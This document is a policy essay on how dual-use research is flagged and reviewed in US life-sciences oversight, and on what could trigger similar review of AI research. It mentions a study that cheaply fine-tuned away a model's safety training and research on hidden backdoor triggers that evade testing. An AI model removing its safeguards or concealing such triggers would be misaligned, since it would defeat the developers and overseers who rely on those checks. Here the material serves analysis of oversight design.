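Two studies have looked for dangerous research without relying on official flags. For *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (2024), Gillum, Tran and colleagues sent a questionnaire in spring 2024 to 1,096 people who manage biosafety and biosecurity at research institutions. Of these, 541 answered at least part of it, and the researchers excluded 21 of them because they worked outside the United States.

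Respondents were asked whether their workplace did research subject to the DURC policy; 126 said yes, 231 said no and 50 did not know. The 126 yes answers are not comparable to NIH's ten designated projects, since research that uses a listed agent can be subject to the policy even if no one has decided that it is of concern.

The answers about enhanced pandemic pathogens are more troubling. Sixty-four respondents, from at least 49 institutions, said their workplace did research that might generate one, but only three institutions had submitted such research to the health department for review. Gillum and colleagues suggest that the respondents may have understood the definition differently from the department, that most of the research may not have needed review (presumably because it had no federal funding), or that the department may have been missing most of it. They cannot tell from their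 data which explanation is correct.

A lack of federal funding probably explains only part of the gap. Gillum and colleagues write that 23 of the 64 worked for private companies, but the percentages in their results imply that only about eight of these worked at for-profit firms and about 15 at private non-profit institutions, which include private universities. Most of the rest worked at public institutions. Public institutions and universities commonly receive federal grants, although a particular project may have had other funding.

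A difference in definitions could explain more. The questionnaire covered research that "may generate" an enhanced pandemic pathogen, while the department reviewed proposals that NIH expected to create, transfer or use one. A cautious biosafety officer could answer yes because of a project that NIH would correctly decline to refer. Several respondents could also come from one institution, and the questions did not specify a time period. So the gap between 49 institutions and three is a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure how much the department missed.

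The survey also shows how hard it is to tell whether an institution has more dangerous research or is better at noticing it. Among respondents in teams of five or more, 56% reported research subject to the DURC policy, compared with 14% of those who worked alone. Institutions with more such research presumably hire more staff, but larger teams may also recognize more of it. The respondents, who run the oversight system, rated the policy's effectiveness at reducing risk at 2.8 out of 5 on average.

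*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a public server for biology papers. The researchers searched the titles and abstracts for the names of dangerous agents, techniques and terms from policy documents, which left 2,361 preprints. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria, three times each. The researchers flagged any preprint that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

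Of the 1,000 preprints scored, 232 were flagged, including 114 on criteria based on the DURC categories. If the 1,361 unscored preprints were similar, about 270 of the original 52,713 would meet the DURC-based criteria. That is 0.5%, more than ten times the share that Nature's editors flagged.

A high score means only that an abstract contains technical detail on a worrying subject, and the official definition is much stricter. Abstracts leave out most of the methods, and many authors presumably work in countries where the US policy does not apply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that human experts did not check the scores on a large scale.

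As a control, GPT-4.1 also scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had passed over. Their scores were close to zero, so the model can evidently distinguish research on dangerous pathogens from other biology. It is much less clear that it can pick out the dangerous projects within pathogen research. GPT-4.1 gave the preselected preprints an average score of 1.16, while a second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave them 0.19. Repeated runs of GPT-4.1 did not agree closely enough for firm conclusions on any of the 17 criteria, by the usual statistical standard. Until experts have read the 114 candidate preprints, nobody will know how many are misses.

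### What a count can and cannot establish

Some simple arithmetic shows why a low total is compatible with very different systems. The expected number of dangerous projects that reviewers flag is

number of dangerous projects × share that the rules cover × share of those that reviewers detect.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country with narrow rules has 20 dangerous projects. Its rules cover 40% of them, and reviewers detect 80% of those covered. On average, the country flags 20 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 6.4 projects and misses 13.6, or 68%. A second country has 10 dangerous projects and broader rules that cover 80% of them, with the same detection rate. It also flags an average of 10 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 6.4 projects, but misses only 3.6, or 36%. The number of flagged projects alone would not distinguish the two countries.

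Deterrence can reduce the number of flagged projects. If the narrow rules persuaded half the researchers to drop their dangerous projects, 10 would remain and reviewers would flag 3.2. The country would be safer, but its review system would look half as useful. Nervous reviewers can also raise the number with false alarms, without finding anything dangerous.

If the flags are correct, the count shows that NIH was funding at least ten projects of concern in 2012. It also limits how much the formal procedure can have done. Reviewers can only write risk mitigation plans for projects they have designated, so ten designated projects would lead to about ten plans. Defenders who credit the system with more than that have to argue that it changed what scientists proposed in the first place, and the evidence for that is mainly a survey with a poor response rate and a few known cases.

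The record supports the critics on containment to the extent that formal intervention was rare. To support their criticism of identification, they would need to know what share of dangerous projects went unflagged, and no published figure comes close to showing this. The survey by Gillum and colleagues makes it plausible that a substantial number of dangerous projects involving pandemic pathogens were missed, but it gives no usable estimate of how many.

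### Auditing the projects that nobody flagged

The July 2026 policy makes it possible to estimate how many federally funded biology projects should have been flagged but were not, by auditing a random sample of the unflagged projects. Every scientist who seeks federal money for life-sciences research must sign an attestation stating whether the project falls under the policy. The agencies recheck the attestations for proposals they are considering for funding. The US Government states that a new independent review body also "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations", those stating that a project falls outside the policy, each year.

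In an example of such an audit, again with invented numbers, researchers submit 1,000 negative attestations in a year and the review body audits 250 at random. It finds three projects that the researchers should have flagged. That is 1.2% of the sample, so the best estimate for all 1,000 is 12 misses. If researchers correctly flagged eight other projects, there were about 20 dangerous projects in total, and researchers failed to flag 60% of them.

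Because the auditors found only three misses, chance has a large effect on the estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 31 misses, so the share missed could be anywhere from 33% to 79%. An audit of this size could not distinguish the invented country with narrow rules from the one with broad rules. With ten times as many attestations and everything else in proportion, the range for the share missed would shrink to roughly 52% to 67%.

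The review body could also learn more from the same number of audits by sampling pathogen research more heavily and adjusting for this in the calculation. With a purely random sample, auditors would spend most of their time on projects that nobody could consider dangerous.

The calculation assumes that the auditors are right. If they overlook a fifth of the misses in their sample, the estimate should be 15 instead of 12. If experts disagree about what counts as dangerous, the audit partly measures that disagreement. The sample should therefore also include some projects that researchers did flag, and the auditors should not know which ones these are. That would show how often the auditors fail to recognize a project of concern.

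The US Government's audit clause has several gaps. Because it says "may" and "up to", the review body could audit nothing. The body must publish an annual report on its recommendations to funding agencies, which is more than the public got under the 2012 policy, but it does not have to publish the audit findings. Privately funded projects need no attestation, so the audits cannot be used to estimate how many of them are dangerous.

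It is also unclear which attestations the body will receive. The policy directs agencies to send it all positive and negative attestations "on all potential DGOF [dangerous gain-of-function] research" under consideration. Read literally, that covers only proposals that someone has already marked as potentially dangerous. An audit of those would miss the projects that everyone had overlooked, which are the most important to find. Agencies could fix this by sending every negative attestation.

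The penalties will also affect the number of flagged projects. A scientist who deliberately signs a negative attestation that is false can lose federal funding and be barred from it for up to five years, while one who reports a potentially dangerous project faces a review that should take about 90 days. Some scientists will report doubtful cases to be safe, and others will redesign their projects so that they can honestly sign a negative attestation. A change in the number of flags after 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that dangerous research had become more or less common.

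### Whether AI review could be audited the same way

AI research could have the same kind of audit wherever someone keeps a complete list of the projects that reviewers or authors considered harmless. A large conference could do this fairly easily. If authors had to answer questions about misuse when they submitted a paper, as one proposal for language research would require, the organizers could pick a few hundred papers whose authors saw no danger and ask experts to judge them afresh. A language model could help choose which papers to sample more heavily, as long as the experts also read some that it classified as harmless.

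AI auditors would have one advantage over biologists, since they can run a released model and see what it does. If the developer has published the weights, outsiders can do this without asking permission.

The results would need careful interpretation because an AI model can become more dangerous after reviewers have cleared it. For example, users may find better ways to prompt it or connect it to new tools. An auditor would have to decide whether to judge the reviewers by what they could have known at the time, which measures the quality of the review, or by what the model has turned out to do, which measures the remaining danger. The DURC definition refers to current understanding, which supports the first approach, but the public presumably cares more about the remaining danger. If the model has open weights, discovering a danger that reviewers missed will help only with the next release.

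Company research is the largest obstacle, because an outside auditor has no list of a firm's internal experiments to sample from. The firm would have to keep a register of its projects, including those its staff had judged harmless, and let auditors choose from it. If the firm chose the projects itself, the audit would not be reliable evidence about the rest.

Without such a register, a low number of flagged AI projects would be even harder to interpret than NIH's ten. NIH at least knew that it had looked at 381 outside projects with dangerous agents. AI has no agreed equivalent of that pool, and the number flagged would depend heavily on how reviewers defined misuse. A broad definition could cover most research on language models, while one that required a direct route to mass harm might cover almost none. The number could also fall because companies had stopped publishing. If review takes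 place only when researchers submit a paper or release a model, it will miss the most dangerous results of a company that keeps them to itself.

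## Lists of covered agents, and what would take their place in AI

NIH could find the 381 outside projects it checked in 2012 because it could sort its grants by pathogen. The 2014 procedure also depended on identifying the agent, since only work with one of the fifteen agents on its list had to go to an institution's committee. A similar review process for AI research would need a substitute for that list.

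### Why the government used a list

A list of covered agents is easy to apply. A scientist knows which microbes she has, so she can tell whether the rule covers her without estimating probabilities, and two universities with the same microbe will reach the same answer.

The list also took little work to apply. All fifteen agents were select agents, which a laboratory may generally hold only if it has registered with the federal government, so most universities already had a record of who worked with them. Of the tens of thousands of projects NIH supports each year, only 200 to 300 involved listed agents, about one in a hundred at most, and nobody had to spend time judging the rest.

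Lawyers would add that a list makes it predictable which projects the rules cover. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal funding, and that penalty is hard to justify if the institution could not have known the rules applied. A list also protects scientists, because officials cannot require review of a project just because they are more pessimistic about its risks.

### What the list missed and what it caught needlessly

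The National Academies found that the trigger both missed worrying research and caught some that needed no oversight. Their news release, *Policies Governing Dual-Use Research in the Life Sciences Are Fragmented* (2017), gives synthetic biology and gene drives as examples of what the fifteen agents and seven kinds of experiment left out. A gene drive is a genetic change that passes to far more than the usual half of an animal's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population. One that wiped out a pollinating insect could do great damage to farming without involving a pathogen.

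In the full report, the National Academies also list computational modelling, genome editing, neuroscience and the isolation of new microbes among the gaps. The committee relied on expert presentations and commissioned papers and did not count projects. Its task excluded recommendations, so it did not propose a better trigger for oversight.

Two published experiments show how a policy based on a list of agents can miss worrying research. The modified mousepox virus that killed immunized mice in 2001 predates the policies, but they would not have covered the same experiment in an American laboratory in 2016, because mousepox was not a listed agent. The Fink committee's categories, which had no list attached, would have covered it. In 2018 a Canadian team published its reconstruction of horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthesized DNA. Critics feared that this would make smallpox easier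 to recreate. The 2014 policy covered recreating an extinct agent only if it was listed, and horsepox was not. Even with a longer list, the US policy would probably not have applied, because the project was Canadian and privately funded.

Lists also catch research that doesn't need review. The 2014 policy set no minimum quantity for botulinum toxin, so a laboratory that used traces of it to block nerve signals had to notify its committee. Such a false alarm creates some paperwork, provided the committee can dismiss it quickly. Failing to catch research that does need review can do far more harm, and probably nobody will notice the failure at the time.

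In *When All Research Is Dual Use*, a 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, Sam Weiss Evans objects to the thinking behind lists. Evans expects new threats to come from places where nobody is looking, and complains that oversight devotes substantial resources to research that officials already know might be worrying and barely any to the rest. Evans would instead treat all research as dual use and have researchers, funders and officials think about security throughout a project. The Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, for example, already includes security, legal and ethics experts in its proposal reviews.

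This explains well why lists go wrong, but it does not offer a replacement. If all research is dual use, the label cannot help a committee decide which of 500 proposals to read closely. Evans partly concedes this by describing the usefulness of lists as "very limited, though still essential".

### From a longer list to no list

The merged policy of May 2024 kept a list and lengthened it. One of the policy's two categories covered all select agents and some other dangerous pathogens. The other covered any pathogen, listed or not, that an experiment might turn into a pandemic threat. Pandora Report's *A Risky Review of Research* (2024) says the policy mixed list-based and risk-based approaches, as did a bill then before Congress. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist and longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the *New York Times*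 that it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance.

The people who would have had to apply the policy were less impressed. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025), in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives*, analysed a two-day workshop held in October 2024 with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. One participant asked how anyone was supposed to define "directly" and "reasonably". Another worried about having to review every experiment on campus that changed the host range of *E. coli*. Ordinary *E. coli* was probably outside the policy, since that category covered only listed agents, but the text was unclear enough that a professional could read it and still be unsure.

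Participants wanted worked examples from real papers, and one suggested borrowing the graded confidence levels that intelligence agencies use. Another thought colleagues were focusing too much on the policy's wording and should follow its intent. The organizers had invited people through professional networks. Nobody had yet used the policy, so some of the confusion might have faded with practice. Practice would probably not have resolved one participant's complaint that people need a list for guidance, but once they have one, anything not on it seems automatically acceptable.

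The July 2026 policy abolished the list. The US Government now defines a biological agent as any microorganism, infectious material or toxin, or a component of one, that can harm a living thing, spoil food, water or equipment, or damage natural resources. Research with such an agent counts as dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes, and if it "could result in significant negative societal consequences".

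The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the old experimental effects, but the one about immunity no longer exempts work with a clinical or agricultural justification. An extinct agent no longer has to be on a list to be covered, which closes the gap that horsepox exposed. Gene drives in insects still seem to fall outside the definition, because an insect is neither a microbe nor infectious material.

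Because the definition of an agent is so wide, the condition about consequences has to exclude most harmless research. The US Government defines significant negative societal consequences as an event with "a substantially negative outcome" for something critical, such as public health, farming or the economy. This is little more than a paraphrase of the term. The policy's examples are more helpful. They include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

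The harm can also include an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is itself dangerous. The modified mousepox virus threatened only mice, but someone might have tried the same method on smallpox. Two committees could reasonably disagree about whether that possibility counts as a harm.

### The ban and the review body

DGOF research cannot receive federal funds. According to Nextgov, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya defended this ban on the principle that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. "Potential DGOF" research, which could produce one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences, can still receive federal funds after a review.

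The scientist and her institution's committee first write a risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. A single independent body that serves all the funding agencies then recommends whether to fund the project, and the funding agency decides. The body's members are officials and experts in fields including microbiology, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. An agency can request a faster review, within 30 days, for public health or agricultural emergencies and for work critical to national security.

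Under the 2014 procedure, the risk mitigation plan set out how research of concern could go ahead safely. It must now set out how researchers will change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place.

In 2016, the professor who wanted to know how bird flu might escape a poultry vaccine could have done the work under an approved plan. In 2026, she is seeking one of the seven outcomes, and a flu virus that defeats the vaccine could cause heavy trade losses, so on a plain reading she cannot receive federal money. She might appeal to a footnote instructing reviewers to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible consequences. The US Government does not explain whether a poultry vaccine counts as a medical countermeasure, or how much weight such a benefit carries in deciding whether a project is banned.

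### How people have read the broad wording

Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 policy, was less sure about its successor. He told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that the ways of implementing it "range from too permissive to too restrictive". In the same article, Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said she thinks the government intends to discourage infectious-disease research. A vague rule can do that whatever its drafters intended, because cautious scientists will avoid any work it might cover.

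NIH has already tried to apply similar wording, under a May 2025 executive order that required it to find and suspend dangerous gain-of-function projects. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV, tuberculosis and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. Twelve of the 22 came under the order's category for resistance to treatment, which uses the same language as the July 2026 policy. By the group's account, most of the 22 funded research on how the bacterium resists antibiotics or evades the immune system. Tuberculosis was not a listed agent, so none of them would have met the 2014 trigger.

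Treatment Action Group wants tuberculosis research to continue, so its opinion that these projects were safe is not neutral. But some NIH staff seem to have agreed. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute had identified the projects that might meet the definition and then "inappropriately" shortened the list by deciding which ones did. Matthew Memoli, the principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. NIH's defence is that it had asked for possible cases, and that the staff should not have decided which ones met the definition. Even so, two groups in the same agency used the same definition and produced different lists.

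Agency guidance could settle many doubtful cases, but it is late. It was due within 120 days, by 17 November, or by 25 November if the period is counted from the policy's public release on 28 July, as Cobb (2026) does in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. No agency seems to have issued guidance by early December. Another clause gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027.

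Life-sciences oversight has now used both precise and broad triggers. The precise trigger, a list of fifteen agents, became outdated because the government left it unchanged from 2012 until it wrote the 2024 policy. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that policy rarely moves as quickly as science, but twelve years is slow even for policy. The broad trigger can stay current because it covers microbes that nobody has discovered yet, but its effect depends on who applies it.

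Both faults could be partly fixed. An official required to revise the list every year could have kept it more current. A single review body may become consistent as it builds a record of decisions, though it will depend on thousands of scientists, and on the agencies that check them, to recognize which proposals need its review.

### Whether a model can be a listed agent

A government can list a pathogen because scientists already know that it is dangerous, it stays much the same from one laboratory to the next, and few laboratories have it. A general-purpose language model differs in all three respects. Its developer finds out what it can do after training it. Users can change its abilities by training it further or connecting it to other software. Millions of people may use it, mostly for harmless things. If review were compulsory for any project that used a listed model, committees would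 have to review a large share of current computer science research and a fair amount of linguistics research.

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means that they are capable enough to do harm on a large scale. A model gets onto the list by meeting other criteria, chiefly the amount of computing used to train it, so the list itself cannot serve as the trigger for oversight. The Act places its duties on the company that provides the model, whereas the DURC rules applied to the scientist who used the pathogen.

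Specialized models are closer to listed agents. If a model predicts which mutations help a virus infect human cells, regulators can name the danger in advance. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at a thousandth of the computing power that applied to other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. For general-purpose models, something other than the model's identity has to trigger oversight.

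### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Under the EU's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model).

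No other AI trigger is as clear. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, using the rule of thumb

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on.

The same calculation shows that compute thresholds can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one. A month later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model built on V3. R1 scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. The European Commission can individually designate a model below its threshold, but this helps only if it notices the model in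 time.

Most research papers would fall even further below the thresholds. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes removing most of the safety training from a large Meta model for less than $200. A method like that fits the DURC definition much more closely than an expensive training run does.

The false alarms are large models that have become unremarkable. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, was among the strongest open-weight models of 2024, but smaller models have since overtaken it.

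Compute thresholds also go out of date quickly. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. If that continued, developers could match a 10²⁶-operation model two years later with an eighth of the compute, 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. A fixed threshold would miss a growing number of capable models. It would also catch more models in total, because companies keep spending more on training. California does require a state department to consider each year, starting by January 2027, whether the definitions need changing.

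### Research topic

A topic trigger would list subjects such as hacking, deception by AI systems, or the design of toxic molecules. It is the closest equivalent to the experimental effects in life-sciences oversight, and a funder or conference could apply it to a title and abstract.

A list of worrying topics would miss research whose danger lies outside its stated purpose. Evans's essay in Issues in Science and Technology describes researchers at a drug company who had spent years building models to predict toxicity so that they could avoid it. When they had to prepare a talk on misuse, they set the models to look for toxicity instead. In under six hours, the models produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers did not synthesize any of them. Such a list would be unlikely to have included drug safety, just as a biologist would not have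 expected trouble from a contraceptive for rodents.

The topic trigger would also catch much defensive research. People who study how to break into computers or bypass a model's safety training are often trying to prevent such attacks, but their abstracts look much like those of people who aren't. The suspended tuberculosis grants suggest that officials who judge such projects by subject could suspend defensive work too.

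Broad topics go out of date slowly, but experts disagree about which ones belong on the list. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle it in other ways. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. A list of topics that trigger oversight, if written between those decisions, would have been controversial whether or not it included persuasion.

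### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold makes review compulsory once tests show that a model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability. Companies have used such thresholds for several years. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets High and Critical levels for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. In May 2025, Anthropic's threshold for stronger protections was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. The Californian law requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, but lets them choose the level.

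This trigger measures danger more directly than compute or topic does, and it would have treated R1 and o1 alike if they performed alike. But "significantly help" is no easier to define than "directly misapplied" in the biologists' rules, and test scores do not settle whether a model meets the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied the stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established this. OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent that July. Either decision may have been a false alarm, but neither company could easily have found out without taking the risk.

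Testers can miss an ability because they fail to draw it out or because they test for the wrong one. Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden triggers into language models, which suggests a worse possibility, since a tester who does not know the trigger would find nothing.

The description of a dangerous ability can remain valid for years, but the tests for it become outdated much faster. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, a test can no longer show that any of them is safe, and someone has to write a harder one.

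A more basic problem is that capability thresholds are hard for a small research group to apply. Checking whether anthrax is on a list takes a minute, but thoroughly testing whether a model can help with weapons requires specialists, and sometimes trials that compare people who have the model with people who do not.

### Planned open-weight release

Review could also be required whenever a developer plans to publish a model's weights. Developers would know in advance whether the rule applied, and review would happen at the last point when it could still make a difference. The rule would need little updating as models improve, because publishing weights will remain irreversible.

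OpenAI did something of this kind voluntarily before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking, reasoning that a malicious user would do the same. They concluded that it still fell short of the High level. This is a better test than examining the model as released, though it covers only the methods available at the time.

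On its own, this trigger would produce a great many false alarms. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosts more than a million of them, and most are small or are minor variations on others. The trigger would also miss every dangerous model that a company keeps to itself or offers only through its own website, and every paper that describes a dangerous method without releasing a model. The AI Act instead gives open-source models lighter duties, exempting them from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

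### Using more than one trigger

| Trigger | Main misses | Main false alarms | How fast it dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | Efficient models; cheap but dangerous methods | Large models that others have overtaken | Within a few years |
| Research topic | Dangers outside the stated purpose | Defensive research | Slowly, but experts disagree on the topics |
| Capability threshold | Abilities that testers do not find | Models that developers cannot rule out | Tests quickly, definitions slowly |
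| Planned open-weight release | Closed models; papers without models | Most small models | Hardly at all |

A regulator could offset some of these faults by using compute as an easy first screen and then requiring capability tests, which is roughly what California does with large developers. The 2014 procedure similarly began with a quick check of the agent, followed by slower judgments about effects and misuse. A lower compute threshold for models with open weights would also make sense, because nobody can correct a mistake after release.

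That combination would work for models, but it would do little about a paper that explains how to remove a model's safeguards for $200, because the project would use hardly any compute and wouldn't have to release a model. Of the four triggers, only research topic would reliably send such a paper to a committee. It would also send a great many papers by people trying to make models safer, and the committee would have to tell them apart.

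## Whether reviewers agree on what is dangerous

A committee that has to tell dangerous papers from defensive ones must judge who might misuse the work, how much skill that would take and how much harm could follow, and different people judge these things differently. The same is true of any trigger for review that is broader than a list, including the very wide definition in the July 2026 policy. Two universities will agree on whether a microbe is on a list, but they may disagree on whether a result could have serious consequences.

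The main test of such a system is therefore whether its reviewers agree. If one committee stops a project that another would approve, whether a scientist can pursue it depends on where she works, and the public is only as safe as the most lenient committee allows. Agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, since they may all overlook the same thing. But it is much easier to measure than accuracy, because there are few known cases of misuse to check their judgments against.

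### An experiment with four student projects

The most direct evidence comes from Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*. They took their material from iGEM, an annual competition in which teams, mostly of undergraduates, spend a summer engineering organisms to do new things. Between July and November 2021, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 recent competitors each assessed up to four real projects from past years:

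- insects that carry protective viruses to crops, where the viruses kill harmful bacteria (someone might use the same method to spread harmful viruses);
- cells that build proteins from amino acids not found in ordinary proteins (which might help someone design new toxins or get past the checks on orders for synthetic DNA);
- a cockroach-killing fungus that evades the insect's immune system (a method that might strengthen other pathogens);
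- *E. coli* that make psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms (which might make an illegal drug cheap, or tempt thieves).

None of the four involved a listed agent, so neither the 2014 policy nor the 2024 one would have required a committee to review them. They are therefore a fair test of how reviewers judge danger without a list.

Between 8 and 11 experts rated each project. Each expert read a four-to-eight-page packet that omitted iGEM's own risk assessment, then answered questions about the size and likelihood of possible harms and benefits, adapted from the government's 2014 guide for institutions. The expert then rated the project's overall risk from 1 to 5 under the official definition of DURC.

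On two of the four projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. Their ratings varied as much as the students' did, although Greene and colleagues had expected shared knowledge to bring the experts closer together. The average ratings of three projects were statistically indistinguishable. The fourth, the cockroach fungus, had a lower average risk rating, at 1.6 from the experts. Yet iGEM regards that project as a near miss and added rules on gain-of-function work in 2019. iGEM may have overreacted, but if it didn't, the reviewers gave the lowest risk ratings to the project that deserved the most attention.

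Greene and colleagues also asked experts what percentage of current synthetic biology had the potential to be DURC. Given the official definition, the experts gave answers from 3% to 100%, with an average of 46%. Some may have taken "potential" to mean any conceivable misuse. Greene and colleagues think the large majority of such research has little or no DURC potential, so their own estimate is far below the experts' average.

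The official questions do not seem to have changed many reviewers' minds. Students rated each project after reading about it and again after answering the questions, and the average rating stayed the same. This is suggestive at most, because some students may have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs, and the experts rated each project only once.

### Disagreement about safeguards

Reviewers who disagree about risk might still agree on what to do, so Greene and colleagues asked about eight possible safeguards, from extra training to stopping the project. They counted a reviewer as endorsing a safeguard if they thought the team should seriously consider it or should not continue without it.

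Two experts picked at random agreed about 60% of the time on whether a project needed a given safeguard. Experts endorsed 2.43 of the eight safeguards on average, and two people choosing at random at that rate would agree about 58% of the time. Agreement was higher, at 81%, on whether to modify or stop a project, mainly because few experts wanted to do either. On the six milder safeguards, it was 53%.

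Some of the disagreements were serious. Two of eight experts endorsed stopping the insect project, and one of eight endorsed stopping the psilocybin project, while the rest would have let both continue.

These individuals worked alone, whereas an institutional review entity (IRE) has at least five members who talk to each other. Greene and colleagues estimated how often a random group of five would include nobody who wanted to stop the project. The probability is (1 − 2/8)⁵, or 24%, for the insect project and 51% for psilocybin, so a committee could easily approve either project without hearing the case against it.

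A related calculation shows how often two committees would reach different decisions. Suppose that 40% of experts would restrict a project, and that five experts chosen at random decide by majority vote. The probability that three, four or five of them vote to restrict it is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.317,

or about 32%. The probability that two such committees decide differently is 2 × 0.317 × 0.683, or about 43%. If only 10% of experts would restrict the project, the second figure falls below 2%.

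The 40% is hypothetical, but it is close to what the experiment implies for the milder safeguards. If experts split 40 to 60, two chosen at random will agree 52% of the time, and the observed rate was 53%. Tripling the committee to 15 members would help only a little, because two committees of that size would still disagree about 34% of the time.

Some committees may impose a restriction whenever one member insists on it, rather than deciding by majority, and this changes which projects get inconsistent treatment.

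| Experts who would restrict | Majority vote: committee restricts | Majority vote: two committees differ | One member can insist: committee restricts | One member can insist: two committees differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 2% | 41% | 48% |
| 25% | 10% | 19% | 76% | 36% |
| 40% | 32% | 43% | 92% | 14% |

Majority voting gives consistent decisions on projects that worry only a few experts, but it nearly always overrules those few, who may have noticed something the others missed. Letting a single member's objection decide gives the minority a say, but it makes the outcome close to 50-50 when 10% of experts object.

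None of these figures reflects the effect of discussion, which could help. Groups often judge better than individuals, and one member may know something the others do not, such as what terrorists are able to do. Discussion can also strengthen a view that most members already hold. Greene and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that IREs approve nearly everything, which would make their decisions very consistent but useless.

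The experiment probably overstates disagreement in other ways too. A separate group of experts had picked the four projects as worth reviewing, and iGEM bars work with the most dangerous pathogens, so the reviewers saw no obviously safe or obviously dangerous projects. They also couldn't question the teams, and several complained that they had too little information. There were only 18 reviewers, all volunteers from North America or Europe, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But borderline projects are the ones that need a committee's judgment, and the reviewers disagreed about them too widely for the small sample to be the whole explanation.

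### Clearer wording and better procedures

Clearer rules are an obvious remedy, but the government has been slow to provide them. Under P3CO review, a funding agency had to refer a proposal to the health department if it "reasonably anticipated" that the work would involve an enhanced pandemic pathogen. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that the department's framework set no standard for this phrase. One expert told GAO that some people might take it to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. The framework referred to examples, but these repeated the definition without making it more specific.

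Health department officials told GAO that the wording of the criteria was open to subjective interpretation, while NIH officials called the criteria well defined. Yet NIAID, the NIH institute that had referred every proposal the department had reviewed, had written guidance telling its staff to refer doubtful cases. An institute that read the criteria strictly would have referred fewer, so nobody can say how far interpretation explains why only four proposals had been referred by July 2025.

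GAO recommended that the department and its funding agencies write down a standard. The department neither agreed nor disagreed. The merged 2024 policy explained the phrase, but the May 2025 executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) pointed out that it was unclear whether the older policies still governed the research in the meantime. Officials told GAO in March 2025 that they were still working on the recommendation, but they had not carried it out by that December, according to GAO's 2026 report.

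The July 2026 policy replaced the White House guidance behind P3CO review, so the recommendation is now largely moot. The US Government now defines "has the potential" much as the 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated". That definition at least makes clear that the result does not have to be certain. But whether research is banned or only needs review depends on a different phrase, "substantial risk", and the policy does not say how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

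Final decisions should be more consistent now that they rest on the advice of a single national body, and the White House science office and the agencies may also check a sample of studies for consistency. But scientists and local committees still make the first assessment, and the 2025 pause on dangerous gain-of-function research shows how much can depend on their judgment. NIH suspended more than 40 awards, and its deputy director reportedly flagged 172 others for possible suspension, according to Treatment Action Group. If NIH was unsure about roughly four times as many awards as it suspended, thousands of scientists are unlikely to apply similar wording consistently.

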